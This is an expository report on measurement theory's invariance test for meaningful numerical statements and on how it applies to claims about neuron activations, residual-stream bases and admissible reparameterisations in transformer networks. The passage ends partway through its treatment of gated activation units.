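# When claims about neurons are meaningful: measurement theory's invariance test applied to neural activations

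## Meaningful statements, scales of measurement and neuron readouts

Measurement theory studies how numbers can represent attributes such as length, weight and temperature. In measurement theory, a numerical statement is meaningful if its truth does not depend on which of several equally good scales is used. Interpretability research also relies on numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes this research as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers record the values that a unit inside a neural network takes on many inputs, and from these they infer what the unit is for. This practice is older than today's language models. The paper cites studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that followed quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation.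 Such readouts may not pass measurement theory's test, because some of the numbers depend on coordinates that could have been different without changing what the network computes.

We can compare the claim "It is 20 degrees, twice as warm as yesterday," based on a thermometer reading, with the claim "This neuron is twice as active on French as on German," based on a network's recorded values.

If the temperature was 10 °C yesterday and is 20 °C today, the ratio of the two readings is 2. The same temperatures give a ratio of 1.36 in Fahrenheit (68 and 50) and 1.04 in kelvins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains the problem using 60 °C and 30 °C: the first is not twice as hot as the second, because 0 °C is only a conventional starting point, and an object at 0 °C still has a temperature. Whether a claim that one neuron reading is twice another has the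 same fault depends on how the neuron's numbers could be changed while preserving everything they are supposed to represent. The permissible changes are familiar for thermometers but take some work to find for networks.

### What a scale leaves open

The usual classification of scales came out of a quarrel about psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its 19 members were still far apart when they filed their final report in 1940. One of them held that a law connecting the intensity of a sensation with the intensity of its stimulus was meaningless until somebody gave a sense to the addition of sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied with a very liberal proposal. Measurement is the assignment of numerals to objects or events according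 to rules, and different rules produce different kinds of scale. (Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, had an interest in the matter: the committee had used his own loudness scale as its test case.)

A useful rule for assigning numbers to things makes relations among the numbers match relations among the things. When we measure rods, the longer rod gets the larger number, and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their separate numbers. Multiplying a length in inches by 2.54 converts it to centimetres. Both units represent the same facts about rods, so the choice between them is a convention. A transformation of the numbers is admissible if it preserves everything they are meant to represent, and Stevens classified scales by the transformations they allow.

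| Scale | Example | Admissible transformations | A claim that survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | numbers on football players | any one-to-one substitution | these two players have different numbers |
| Ordinal | hardness of minerals | any change that keeps the order | diamond is harder than ruby |
| Interval | Celsius and Fahrenheit, calendar dates | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | today's rise in temperature was double yesterday's |
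| Ratio | length, mass | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | this rod is twice as long as that one |
| Absolute | counting | none, except leaving x as it is | there are seven people in the room |

The first four rows come from Stevens. The absolute scale appears in *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963), a long handbook chapter that formalized the subject. Each row allows only some of the transformations in the row above it, so a claim that is meaningful on an ordinal scale is also meaningful on an interval or ratio scale, but the reverse isn't always true.

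An ordinal scale gives the order of things but not the size of the differences between them. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, gives diamond 10, ruby 9 and talc 1. Robinson's *A Set-Theoretical Approach to Empirical Meaningfulness of Measurement Statements* (1963) repeats a remark from an old engineering journal that the one step from ruby to diamond is probably at least as large a difference in hardness as the eight steps from talc to ruby. Football numbers only identify players, without ranking them, and Frederic Lord based a well-known 1953 objection to Stevens's approach on them.

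One cannot determine a scale's type from the numbers alone, as Suppes and Zinnes insist. For them, a scale has three components: the things with their empirical relations, a system of numbers with its own relations, and the function that assigns the numbers to the things. Someone who has only the assigned numbers cannot tell whether adding 5 to all of them would be harmless. Likewise, a column of numbers from a neural network looks the same whether or not its zero means something.

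### Statements that survive, and statements that do not

Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if every admissible transformation of the numbers in it leaves its truth value as it was. They lead up to the definition with some sentences that leave out all units on purpose. Slightly reworded, four of them are:

1. Stendhal weighed 150 on September 2, 1839.
2. On July 3, 1814, Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen.
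3. Today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's.
4. The difference between today's and yesterday's maximum is 0.95 times the difference between today's and tomorrow's.

The claim that the man weighs "150", with no unit, fails the invariance test. A man who weighs 150 pounds weighs 68 kilograms, so the claim can be true in pounds and false in kilograms. The comparison with Jane Austen passes because changing from pounds to kilograms multiplies both weights by the same constant, which cancels when we divide one weight by the other.

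For the ratio of two temperatures, they use maxima of 110 and 100 °F, whose ratio is 1.10, so the sentence is true. In centigrade the same maxima are 43.3 and 37.8, whose ratio is 1.15, so the sentence is false. The sentence about differences has the same truth value on both scales. With maxima of 60, 79 and 99 °F on three successive days, the two differences are −19 and −20, and their ratio is 0.95. In centigrade the maxima are about 15.6, 26.1 and 37.2, the differences are about −10.6 and −11.1, and the ratio is again 0.95. Replacing every x with ax + b leaves the ratio of differences unchanged, because subtraction removes b and division removes a.

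A sentence can pass the invariance test and still be false. If Stendhal was lighter than Jane Austen on that July day, the sentence about the two of them is false in pounds, kilograms and every other unit of weight, and it is meaningful because its truth value is the same in all of them. Roberts made the point in 1985 with the claim that he weighs more than the elephant in the zoo, which is false on all acceptable scales of weight. He commented that "Meaningfulness is not the same as truth," as quoted in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement*. Meaningless sentences are neither true nor false, and Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, explored a logic whose three values are true, false and meaningless.

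The invariance test applies to whole statements, so it doesn't rule out any operation in itself. Suppes and Zinnes show that adding temperatures is harmless in some statements but not in others. "The maxima of Monday and Tuesday add up to more than Wednesday's" is meaningless on an interval scale. With readings of 1, 2 and 2 it is true, since 1 + 2 > 2, but an interval scale allows us to subtract 1 from every reading, and the statement then becomes 0 + 1 > 1, which is false. "The average maximum in January exceeds the average maximum in February" is meaningful, even though computing averages involves adding, because the shift b appears once on each side and cancels.

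Scientists have a practical reason to care whether a formula is meaningful. The Stefan–Boltzmann law states that a hot surface radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, and Robinson points out that this formula is meaningful only for temperatures measured from absolute zero. If a thermometer's zero is arbitrary, the formula is not a candidate for a law, and no experiment with that thermometer could confirm it as it stands.

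If the neuron's numbers lie on a ratio scale, "twice as active on French as on German" is meaningful and may be true. If adding a constant to the numbers would lose no information, that claim fails as the one about the weather does, but "more active on average on French" still passes. If only the order of the numbers matters, even the comparison of averages can fail. Suppose the neuron's values are 0 and 5 on two French words and 2 and 2 on two German ones. French has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. Taking square roots keeps all four values in order, but German then has the higher average, 1.41 against 1.12. The claim that the single highest value fell on a French word still holds.

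Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that one could treat their condition as necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness. The reasons for accepting the condition at all are also weaker than its regular use suggests.

### Claims that name their scale

A sentence that fails the test can easily be repaired by adding the unit. "Today's maximum in degrees Fahrenheit is 1.10 times yesterday's" is either true or false. But Suppes and Zinnes remark that it is an odd sort of fact, about the weather relative to an arbitrary choice. They add that if the choice of Fahrenheit were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would distinguish Fahrenheit from centigrade and so narrow the class of admissible transformations. The idea of such an experiment is absurd for thermometers, but researchers have run experiments of roughly that kind on networks.

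The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson calls "Ada's height in inches is more than twice that of Boris" scale-specific and "Ada is more than twice as tall as Boris" scale-free. *Measured Inference* (Mayo-Wilson, 2025) counts a scale-free sentence as meaningful if and only if all its scale-specific versions have the same truth value. The two sentences about Ada and Boris are therefore either both true or both false. "Ada is three taller than Boris" is meaningless, because Ada could be three inches taller than Boris without being three feet taller. Much of science is scale-free. Galileo's law of free fall makes distance proportional to the square of time without mentioning metres or seconds, and Robinson notes that Newton works almost entirely with proportions in the first two books of the *Principia*, using units only in a few examples.

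Data are always recorded on a particular scale. Mayo-Wilson gives a rule for when a result can be stated without its scale. A scale-specific claim entails the corresponding scale-free claim if the scale-free claim is meaningful and the scale used is permissible for the attribute. This follows because a meaningful claim is true on all permissible scales or on none. If it holds on one, it therefore holds on all of them, which is what the scale-free claim means.

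The requirement that the scale be permissible for the attribute causes the trouble in practice. Mayo-Wilson illustrates it with Geoffrey Loftus's 1978 criticism of memory experiments. Two groups of people try to recall letters after a short and a longer delay. The probability of correct recall drops by about 0.25 in the first group and by about 0.08 in the second. This does not establish that the first group forgets faster, because recall probability need not be a linear function of memory strength, which is what the psychologists care about. On one possible curve relating the two, memory strength falls by 0.2 in the first group and by 0.3 in the second, which reverses the conclusion. The recall data are sound, but they do not lie on a permissible scale for memory.

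There may be a similar gap between a neuron's value and, say, "how strongly the model represents the text as French". We can read the value, but reading it does not establish whether it is a permissible scale for the representation.

Mayo-Wilson notes that the rule covers only strict entailment, not how well evidence supports a conclusion, and only inferences from a claim to the same claim without its scale. Other inferences can still be valid. For example, ranks in a cross-country race are not a permissible scale for running time, but if every runner on one team finished ahead of every runner on the other, it follows that the first team's average time was faster.

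### The numbers inside a transformer

Present-day language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the running total after block i as

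r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of the block's attention layer and m(i) the output of its MLP layer. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. A single entry of the vector is a residual coordinate. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, small models have hundreds of these coordinates and large ones can have tens of thousands.

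An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens. It computes a vector from the residual stream at each position, forms a weighted sum of these vectors, and adds a linear function of the sum to the residual stream at the position it is updating.

An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) treats each token separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. With the constant terms left out, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives its output as

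y = Σᵢ σ(x · Kᵢ) Vᵢ.

Here x is the input vector from the residual stream. For each neuron i, the layer computes the dot product x · Kᵢ by multiplying x entry by entry with the neuron's input weights Kᵢ and adding up the products. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, σ(x · Kᵢ), is the neuron's activation, a single number that determines how much of the vector Vᵢ the neuron adds to the residual stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, a typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates.

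So "the MLP layer's numbers" can mean either the activations of the neurons or the coordinates of the output vector y. The difference matters in practice. When Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, they found sets about a hundred times smaller using neuron activations than using output coordinates.

The last item on the list is the normalisation layer, which adjusts the size of the residual vector before the next layer uses it. LayerNorm subtracts the average of all the coordinates and then normalises. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) describes the newer RMSNorm as a simplification that omits the subtraction. RMSNorm divides each coordinate by the square root of the average squared coordinate (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero).

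The claim about French and German has counterparts in actual research. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses two criteria. The simpler one counts a neuron as activated for a language if its activation is above 0 on every sentence of a dataset in that language. The more selective one estimates how likely the neuron is to activate for each language and keeps neurons for which that probability is concentrated in few languages. In Stevens's terms, whether an activation is above 0 stays the same when activations are multiplied by any positive constant but can change when the zero is shifted, so the simpler criterion depends on the zero of an activation being a real zero.

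### The same point in another basis

A change of coordinates in a network mixes numbers with each other. Temperature units are a poor model for the freedom to choose coordinates, because converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit acts on one number at a time.

Imagine a residual stream with only two coordinates. On some French text its vector is (10, 0), on some German text (5, 10). Each pair of numbers locates a point on a sheet of paper by its distance along two perpendicular axes. The axes are the basis, and the one in which the network stores its numbers is its native basis. Now keep both points where they are and turn the axes, so that the new first axis points along what used to be (0.6, 0.8) and the new second axis along (−0.8, 0.6). To get a point's new coordinates, multiply its old coordinates entry by entry with each of these pairs and add up:

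| | Native basis | Rotated basis |
|---|---|---|
| French vector | (10, 0) | (6, −8) |
| German vector | (5, 10) | (11, 2) |
| Length of the French vector | 10 | 10 |
| Length of the German vector | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Distance between the two | 11.2 | 11.2 |

The first coordinate is twice as large on French as on German in the native basis, but only a little more than half as large (6 against 11) in the rotated basis. The change of basis doesn't move either vector or alter their lengths or the distance between them.

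Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with all the weights that interact with it, does not change the model's behaviour. However, they leave out normalisation layers, and LayerNorm's average over coordinates depends on the particular axes.

Rotating the basis changes a vector's coordinates but not how far it extends along a given direction. Many researchers look for concepts in directions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports the view that the residual stream is organised around functionally significant directions, and sparse autoencoders are one method of searching for them. In the new basis, the direction that used to be the first axis, (1, 0), has coordinates (0.6, −0.8). The French text's vector extends 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10 along it, and the German text's extends 0.6 × 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 5, so the ratio is 2 again. That ratio is a property of the direction,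 which "the first coordinate" picks out only in the original basis. Similarly, if a neuron's input weights are rotated together with the incoming vector, x · Kᵢ keeps its value, and so does the neuron's activation.

Mayo-Wilson's distinction can be adapted to bases, although the adaptation is this report's own. A claim is basis-specific if it names the coordinates it is made in, and basis-free if it does not. A basis-specific claim entails its basis-free counterpart if the basis-free claim has the same truth value in every admissible basis and the original claim's basis is admissible.

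The claim "in the native basis, the French vector is shorter than the German one" doesn't need to mention the basis if rotations are the only admissible changes, because rotations preserve length. It does need to if single axes may also be stretched. Doubling the first axis turns the French and German vectors into (20, 0) and (10, 10), with lengths 20 and 14.1, so the French vector is now longer. The claim "in the native basis, the first coordinate is twice as large on French" is also true, but without the basis it has no clear content at all, much as "three taller than Boris" has none without a unit.

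Karasan (2026) sets a similar requirement in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*. If a statistic is read as a property of the model's function, its value must stay the same under every change of hidden coordinates that the architecture permits and that preserves the function. This is somewhat stricter than requiring a statement's truth value to stay the same. Multiplying all vectors by 3 changes every length, but "the French vector is shorter" keeps its truth value.

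Working methods can fail even the requirement that truth values be invariant. Karasan examined a procedure that estimates how many independent dimensions a passage's token vectors use, and uses the estimate to decide whether the passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The procedure sets its threshold by shuffling the values of each coordinate separately, so the threshold depends on the axes. Across five language models, changes of basis that left the models' functions intact altered a median of 26% of the final decisions. Rerunning the procedure in the original basis with different random shuffles altered none of 1,200 decisions.

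## Deciding what a change of coordinates must leave unchanged

Karasan's requirement combines two conditions, one on the network's function and one on its architecture. Other conditions are possible, and the same claim about a neuron can pass the invariance test under one set and fail under another. The test therefore starts with a choice of what to hold fixed. With lengths, people hardly notice this choice because theorems largely determine it.

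### How measurement theory finds its transformations

A representation theorem states conditions under which numbers can be assigned to things so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things. Suppose someone ranks a finite set of items by preference, without ties. *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) gives a recipe for numbering them. The first item gets any positive fraction r. The second gets r + 1/2 if the person prefers it to the first and r/2 if not, an item between two others gets their average, and so on. The preferred item always has the larger number, so a representation exists. A uniqueness theorem then describes all the other representations. Here, any strictly increasing function of the numbers also preserves the order, so the scale is ordinal.

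Lengths have an order too, but we can also add them by laying rods end to end, which leaves far less freedom in choosing a scale. Take two scales that both respect order and addition, and let h convert readings on one into readings on the other. Then h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y). If h(1) = c, then h(2) = 2c, h(3) = 3c and h(1/2) = c/2, and in general h(x) = cx for every fraction x. Because h also preserves order, the same formula must hold for the numbers between the fractions. The admissible transformations of length are therefore the multiplications by a positive constant, so two scales that assign the same length to one rod assign the same length to every rod.

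Such a theorem depends on the choices made in setting it up. Suppes points out in *Measurement theory and engineering* that we can always get a trivial representation theorem by letting the structures represent themselves. Rizza stresses that modellers also need not treat an attribute as a continuum, or classify scales by their symmetries at all. Still, once we grant that rods can be ordered by length and that their lengths add when they are laid end to end, we can prove which transformations are allowed.

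### Why no such theorem stands behind an activation

When we measure the lengths of rods, we start with the rods and their relations, then assign numbers to represent them. A neuron's activation, σ(x · Kᵢ), is instead a number that the network computes and uses to scale Vᵢ. It may also measure how French a text is, but to prove a representation theorem we would first need relations among texts that the activation mirrors, such as an order or a way of adding texts together. Nobody has supplied these for neurons in general.

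Converting a thermometer reading to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather, but doubling a neuron's activations changes the network's output unless we also halve Vᵢ. The equivalent of a change of unit is therefore a change in one part of the network together with a compensating change in another. Whether the compensation is complete depends on what we want to preserve. Halving Vᵢ restores the output, but not the way the weights would respond to further training.

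The closest counterparts to uniqueness theorems are identifiability results, which establish what else about a network its function determines. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cites conditions under which the function determines the network up to symmetries that come from its architecture and nonlinearities. It also shows that if two separate models behave identically, then under standard assumptions that exclude degenerate cases, an invertible affine map x → Ax + b turns the final layer of one into the final layer of the other. This is the many-dimensional version of converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The paper then identifies which families of probes, meaning functions that compute a score from a layer, stay the same as a whole under such maps. These families form a hierarchy of polynomials. For instance, substituting Ax + b into a quadratic gives another quadratic.

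Each of these theorems assumes a definition of when two models count as the same. Two models can behave identically without being reparameterisations of each other within one architecture. No theorem determines which kind of sameness should leave the truth of a claim about neuron 17 unchanged.

### Four things we could hold fixed

Let "neuron 17 responds to French" mean that the activation of neuron 17 is above zero on French sentences and usually not on others.

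| Held fixed | What may still change | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The input-output function | any invertible recoding inside the network | fails |
| The function and the architecture's form | recodings that leave every layer in its original form | passes if the index moves with the neuron |
| The function and the training process | recodings that training also treats alike | passes if the index moves with the neuron |
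| The stored weights | nothing | passes as it stands |

If a change of coordinates must preserve only the network's input-output function, we can replace a layer's vector with any invertible function of it and undo the replacement before the next layer. Coordinate 17 of the new vector might track German, sentence length, or a mixture of everything in the layer, so a claim about what coordinate 17 tracks may not stay true. The weaker claim that the layer is in different states on two given sentences does stay true, because an invertible map never sends two different states to the same one.

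If we also hold the architecture's form fixed, an MLP layer must still compute Σᵢ σ(x · Kᵢ) Vᵢ. We may reorder the neurons, because the order of terms doesn't affect a sum. Some nonlinearities also let us multiply a neuron's activations by a positive constant, which doesn't change whether an activation is above zero. If reordering moves neuron 17 to place 305, the claim "neuron 17 responds to French" must become "neuron 305 responds to French", which is true of the new weights if the original was true of the old ones. A claim about residual coordinate 17 is generally harder to carry over, because the architecture allows more mixing among residual coordinates.

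The third choice also asks whether the network would learn in the same way. Reordering neurons passes, since the usual random initialisation favours no order and gradient descent updates a neuron in the same way wherever it is stored. Rescaling generally fails. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the algebra for a component that affects the network only through the product BA of two sets of weights. Dividing A by c and multiplying B by c leaves the product alone, but it makes the gradient for A c times as large and the gradient for B c times as small. To first order, one step of gradient descent then changes the product by

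−η(c²U + c⁻²V),

where η is the step size, and U and V are the contributions of A's and B's gradients before rescaling. With c = 3, U counts nine times as much as before and V a ninth as much. Two networks with the same function today can have different functions after one step. Under this choice "neuron 17 is on average twice as active as neuron 18" can therefore be meaningful, whereas under the second choice it fails wherever we may rescale the two neurons separately. The optimiser matters too: Adam, a common one, can single out axes of the residual stream that plain gradient descent treats like any others.

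With the stored weights fixed, only the identity transformation remains, and every claim about a neuron has a definite truth value.

The report uses the second choice unless it names another. Neurons exist only relative to the form of a layer, so the first choice leaves no neurons for a claim to be about. Under the second choice, anyone with the weights can also run the test. Karasan treats a change of coordinates as a controlled intervention in which the inputs and outputs stay fixed, so any change in a statistic must come from the hidden coordinates. The third choice requires knowing how the network was trained, and published weights often come without that information.

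But for some claims the third choice is right. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that if we can rescale components independently, and their gradients are not zero, we can produce any ranking of them by raw gradient without changing the function. If two attention heads have gradients of size 3 and 1 for their A factors, setting c = 6 for the second head raises its gradient to 6 and reverses their order. So the first head's larger gradient is not evidence about what the network has learned, though it may be good evidence about what the next training step will do.

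*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises Barbiero and colleagues' proposal to define interpretability by symmetries on two grounds. It argues that the proposal leaves unclear how violating a symmetry makes an existing method fail in practice, and that people who insist on the symmetries they find interpretable may overlook structure that affects behaviour. Karasan's experiment with evidence checks answers the first criticism for one procedure. The other criticism is harder to dismiss, because a claim that fails under the second choice could still point to something that matters for training or for a particular set of stored weights.

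### When any recoding is admissible

In *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth tries to find out how much interpretability could do under the first choice. He recodes each layer with an arbitrary smooth, reversible function and adjusts the functions between layers to compensate. An interpretability tool should still assign the same meaning to the same structures after this recoding.

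A layer's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input, sums up the layer's behaviour near any one point. Recoding the inputs and outputs multiplies this matrix on both sides by invertible matrices, which can turn it into any other matrix of the same size and rank, so only the rank is left unchanged. For example, if a layer maps 512 numbers to 512 numbers through a summary of 22 numbers, it does so in all coordinates.

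If we look at the whole function instead of one point, we find a few more properties that a change of coordinates can't alter. For example, if a function on the numbers 1 to 5 sends three of them to one value and two to another, no relabelling turns it into a function that sends four to one value and one to another. For smooth changes of coordinates, topology plays the role of these group sizes, such as whether the inputs that give zero form a circle or a line.

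Wentworth himself thought this was too little. He guessed that low-dimensional summaries would make possible a bit less than half of interpretability, with topology adding a small amount. The most serious loss is sparsity. Some coordinate system always makes the layer functions sparse, so we learn nothing from finding sparsity. He considered three ways to restrict the recodings. A preferred coordinate system could come from the data, since neighbouring pixels or words belong together, or from training by gradient descent. He found the third way most promising, which was to reject coordinate systems that a small change in the weights would disrupt.

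A commenter replied that the architecture already restricts the choice of coordinates. ReLU, the nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on one coordinate at a time and so favours the standard axes. Wentworth agreed for linear changes of coordinates, but he had also allowed nonlinear ones, and once those are allowed, ReLU no longer singles out one coordinate system. The commenter also expected the first linear layer to remove any axes inherited from the data. Another commenter pointed out that a convolutional layer, which processes an image through small windows, cannot scramble pixels across distant windows. Similarly, token positions in a transformer keep some link to the text.

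A later comment in effect makes the second choice, allowing only recodings that leave the network at least approximately a neural network. Known identifiability results then show that the function of a ReLU network determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling, except on a set of measure zero. The exceptions are networks that could be expressed with fewer parameters. They may matter more than "measure zero" suggests, because the commenter saw reasons to think that training pushes networks towards them, and real networks are easy to prune.

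If every recoding is permitted, claims about particular coordinates fail, and claims that a network implements an algorithm become far too easy to satisfy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that a network implements an algorithm if, after some permitted recoding, separate groups of the network's variables play the same causal roles as the algorithm's variables, both in normal operation and when we intervene on them. The class of permitted recodings can't be too small, as one of their examples shows. A network receives two pairs of objects and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. An earlier study had failed to find these intermediate results in separate sets of neurons, but found them after rotating the space of a hidden layer.

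*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between two models under all corresponding interventions does not by itself show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. To show that, we also need to assign separate blocks of the network to those variables.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had used triviality arguments against loose definitions of computation, under which almost any mapping is allowed and it is too easy for a system to count as implementing a computation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for neural networks. If the recoding, which the paper calls an alignment map, can be any invertible function of each layer, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable,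 that different inputs never produce the same hidden state, that every layer has some state leading to each output, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's layers. Roughly, if a hidden state retains all the information in the input, a complicated map can use it to compute any value the algorithm needs.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They scored each match by interchange interventions, in which they took the value of a supposed variable from a run on one input, inserted it into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. On the task with two pairs, nonlinear maps scored above 80% even with randomly initialised networks. A second task was to complete text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Among the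 Pythia language models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. Nonlinear maps still aligned the algorithm with the smaller models, and they aligned it perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores from the start of training.

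These scores held on test sentences the maps had not seen. But the maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from training, which means that much of the match came from the map rather than from anything general in the network. Such matches could be ruled out by requiring the maps to generalise to new inputs, or by allowing only linear maps. In the large model, the linear scores followed the model's own progress much more closely. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not give a formal reason to prefer linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. The claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore needs a stated class of recodings, just as a claim about neuron 17 does.

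### Why invariance, and what happens when nothing may change

Measurement theorists can defend invariance without mentioning numbers. An automorphism is a map of a system onto itself that preserves all its relations. Imagine rods of every length, and pair each rod with one twice as long. This pairing is an automorphism because longer rods have longer counterparts, and if two rods laid end to end match a third, so do their counterparts. It also preserves the relation "twice as long as", but not the property "one metre long", since a one-metre rod is paired with a two-metre rod. Luce (1978), in *Dimensionally Invariant Numerical Laws Correspond to Meaningful Qualitative Relations*, states that numerical statements unchanged by all admissible transformations correspond to relations preserved by all automorphisms of the thing measured, a formulation he credits to a suggestion by William Craig.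 On this view, a statement is meaningless if it distinguishes between things that the measured relations don't distinguish.

Roberts (1980), in *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness*, argues that we must consider endomorphisms as well as automorphisms. Endomorphisms preserve the relations but may send several things to one, as measurement often does when it gives two rods of equal length the same number. A map that swaps the rods preserves the statement "these are different rods", but a map that sends both to the first does not, even though it respects every comparison of length. Luce had shown that his kind of meaningfulness carries over between structures that match one to one, and Roberts used endomorphisms to extend the result to many-to-one matches.

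If two neurons in a layer have identical input weights, we can replace them with one neuron whose output vector is the sum of theirs, without changing the function the network computes. The claim "This layer has 4,096 neurons" stays true however we reorder the neurons, but not after this merger. Networks with such duplicates are among the exceptions to the identifiability results for ReLU networks.

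Neither Luce's equivalence nor Roberts's amendment explains why we should identify "meaningful" with "invariant". *Meaningfulness and the Erlanger program of Felix Klein* (Narens, 1988) traces the idea to Klein's proposal that a concept is geometric if and only if the motions of space leave it unchanged. Klein gave no philosophical argument for this, and Narens knew of nobody since who had given a satisfactory one. To see what such an argument would require, he proved that the invariance definition is equivalent to five principles about building meaningful things out of other meaningful things. He found some of these principles reasonable, at least in part, but could not defend others, including the principle that any collection of meaningful things is itself meaningful, even if no rule specifies the collection.

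The definition can also give the wrong answer. If a structure's only automorphism is the identity, every concept counts as meaningful, which Narens considers highly undesirable in most cases. The space-time of general relativity is such a structure, and he writes that it ended the authority of Klein's definition over what is geometric. Luce and his co-authors made a related concession in 1990, in a passage Rizza quotes, writing that because some structures have no automorphism except the identity, "other principles of classification are needed."

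A trained network with all its weights is usually a structure of this kind, since no two of its neurons have exactly the same connections. Applying the defence by automorphisms strictly would therefore lead to the fourth choice, and every claim about neuron 17 would pass. To get a test that some claims fail, we have to leave the particular weights out of the structure and keep only the function and the form of the layers, a step that Luce's theorem does not require.

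## Finding the admissible transformations of each kind of layer

To find the admissible transformations, we hold fixed the function the network computes and the form of its layers. We then change the numbers at one point in the network and use algebra to look for a compensating change in the weights on either side. This always works between two linear maps, because we can multiply the first matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse without changing their product. Neurons, softmax and normalisation layers limit this freedom because they are not linear. The skip connection, which carries the residual stream past each layer, also limits it because it has no weights to adjust.

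### Neurons

With its constant terms (biases) written out, an MLP layer computes

y = Σᵢ σ(Kᵢ · x + bᵢ) Vᵢ.

Let z be the list of the neurons' inputs, zᵢ = Kᵢ · x + bᵢ. We may replace z with Az if the change comes out of the nonlinearity as another linear change, because the output weights can then undo it. The condition is

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z,

where A and B are invertible matrices. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such A the intertwiner group of σ, and they give a uniform method for computing it. Particular cases are much older. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, traces the reordering of hidden units to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990, and sign flips for the nonlinearity tanh to Sussmann in 1992.

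Reordering always satisfies the condition, because σ treats every neuron alike. Mixing neurons never does. Suppose the first neuron's new input were az₁ + bz₂, with neither a nor b zero. Its new activation would have to be a fixed combination of the old activations, and taking slopes with respect to z₁ on both sides gives

a σ′(az₁ + bz₂) = B₁₁ σ′(z₁).

If we vary z₂ and hold z₁ fixed, the left side changes, because a nonlinear function doesn't have a constant slope, while the right side stays the same. Godfrey and colleagues prove this for every σ that is neither constant nor linear and has a slope at all but finitely many points. Each new neuron is therefore an old neuron times a number, and we only need to find which numbers c and m satisfy σ(cz) = mσ(z).

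For ReLU, any positive c works, with m = c:

max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z), so
σ(cKᵢ · x + cbᵢ) (Vᵢ/c) = σ(Kᵢ · x + bᵢ) Vᵢ.

A negative c fails. If c = −1 and z = −1, the left side of the first line is 1, but max(0, z) is 0, so no multiple of it equals 1.

GELU, which GPT-2 uses, multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The condition is then

cz Φ(cz) = mz Φ(z), so
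Φ(cz)/Φ(z) = m/c for every z other than 0.

If c is positive, both Φ(cz) and Φ(z) approach 1 as z grows, so their constant ratio must be 1. Since Φ never takes the same value twice, cz = z and c = 1. If c is negative, Φ(cz) falls while Φ(z) rises, so their ratio can't be constant. This rules out rescaling and leaves only reordering the neurons. For example, doubling the input from 1 to 2 multiplies the activation by 2.3, but doubling it from −1 to −2 multiplies the activation by 0.29.

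GELU almost allows the same rescaling as ReLU, because the two curves nearly coincide away from zero. Godfrey and colleagues measured the gap between GELU(cz) and c · GELU(z) for normally distributed z. For large c, its root-mean-square size is about 0.127c, roughly a fifth of the typical size of c · GELU(z). So the shape of the curve near zero fixes the unit of a GELU neuron.

Gated units are the usual choice in newer language models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, one for a gate and one for a linear branch, and its activation is the product of the two results. In the SwiGLU version σ is SiLU, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the neuron adds σ(Gᵢ · x)(Uᵢ · x) Vᵢ to the output. For any c other than zero,

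σ(Gᵢ · x) (cUᵢ · x) (Vᵢ/c) = σ(Gᵢ · x) (Uᵢ · x) Vᵢ.

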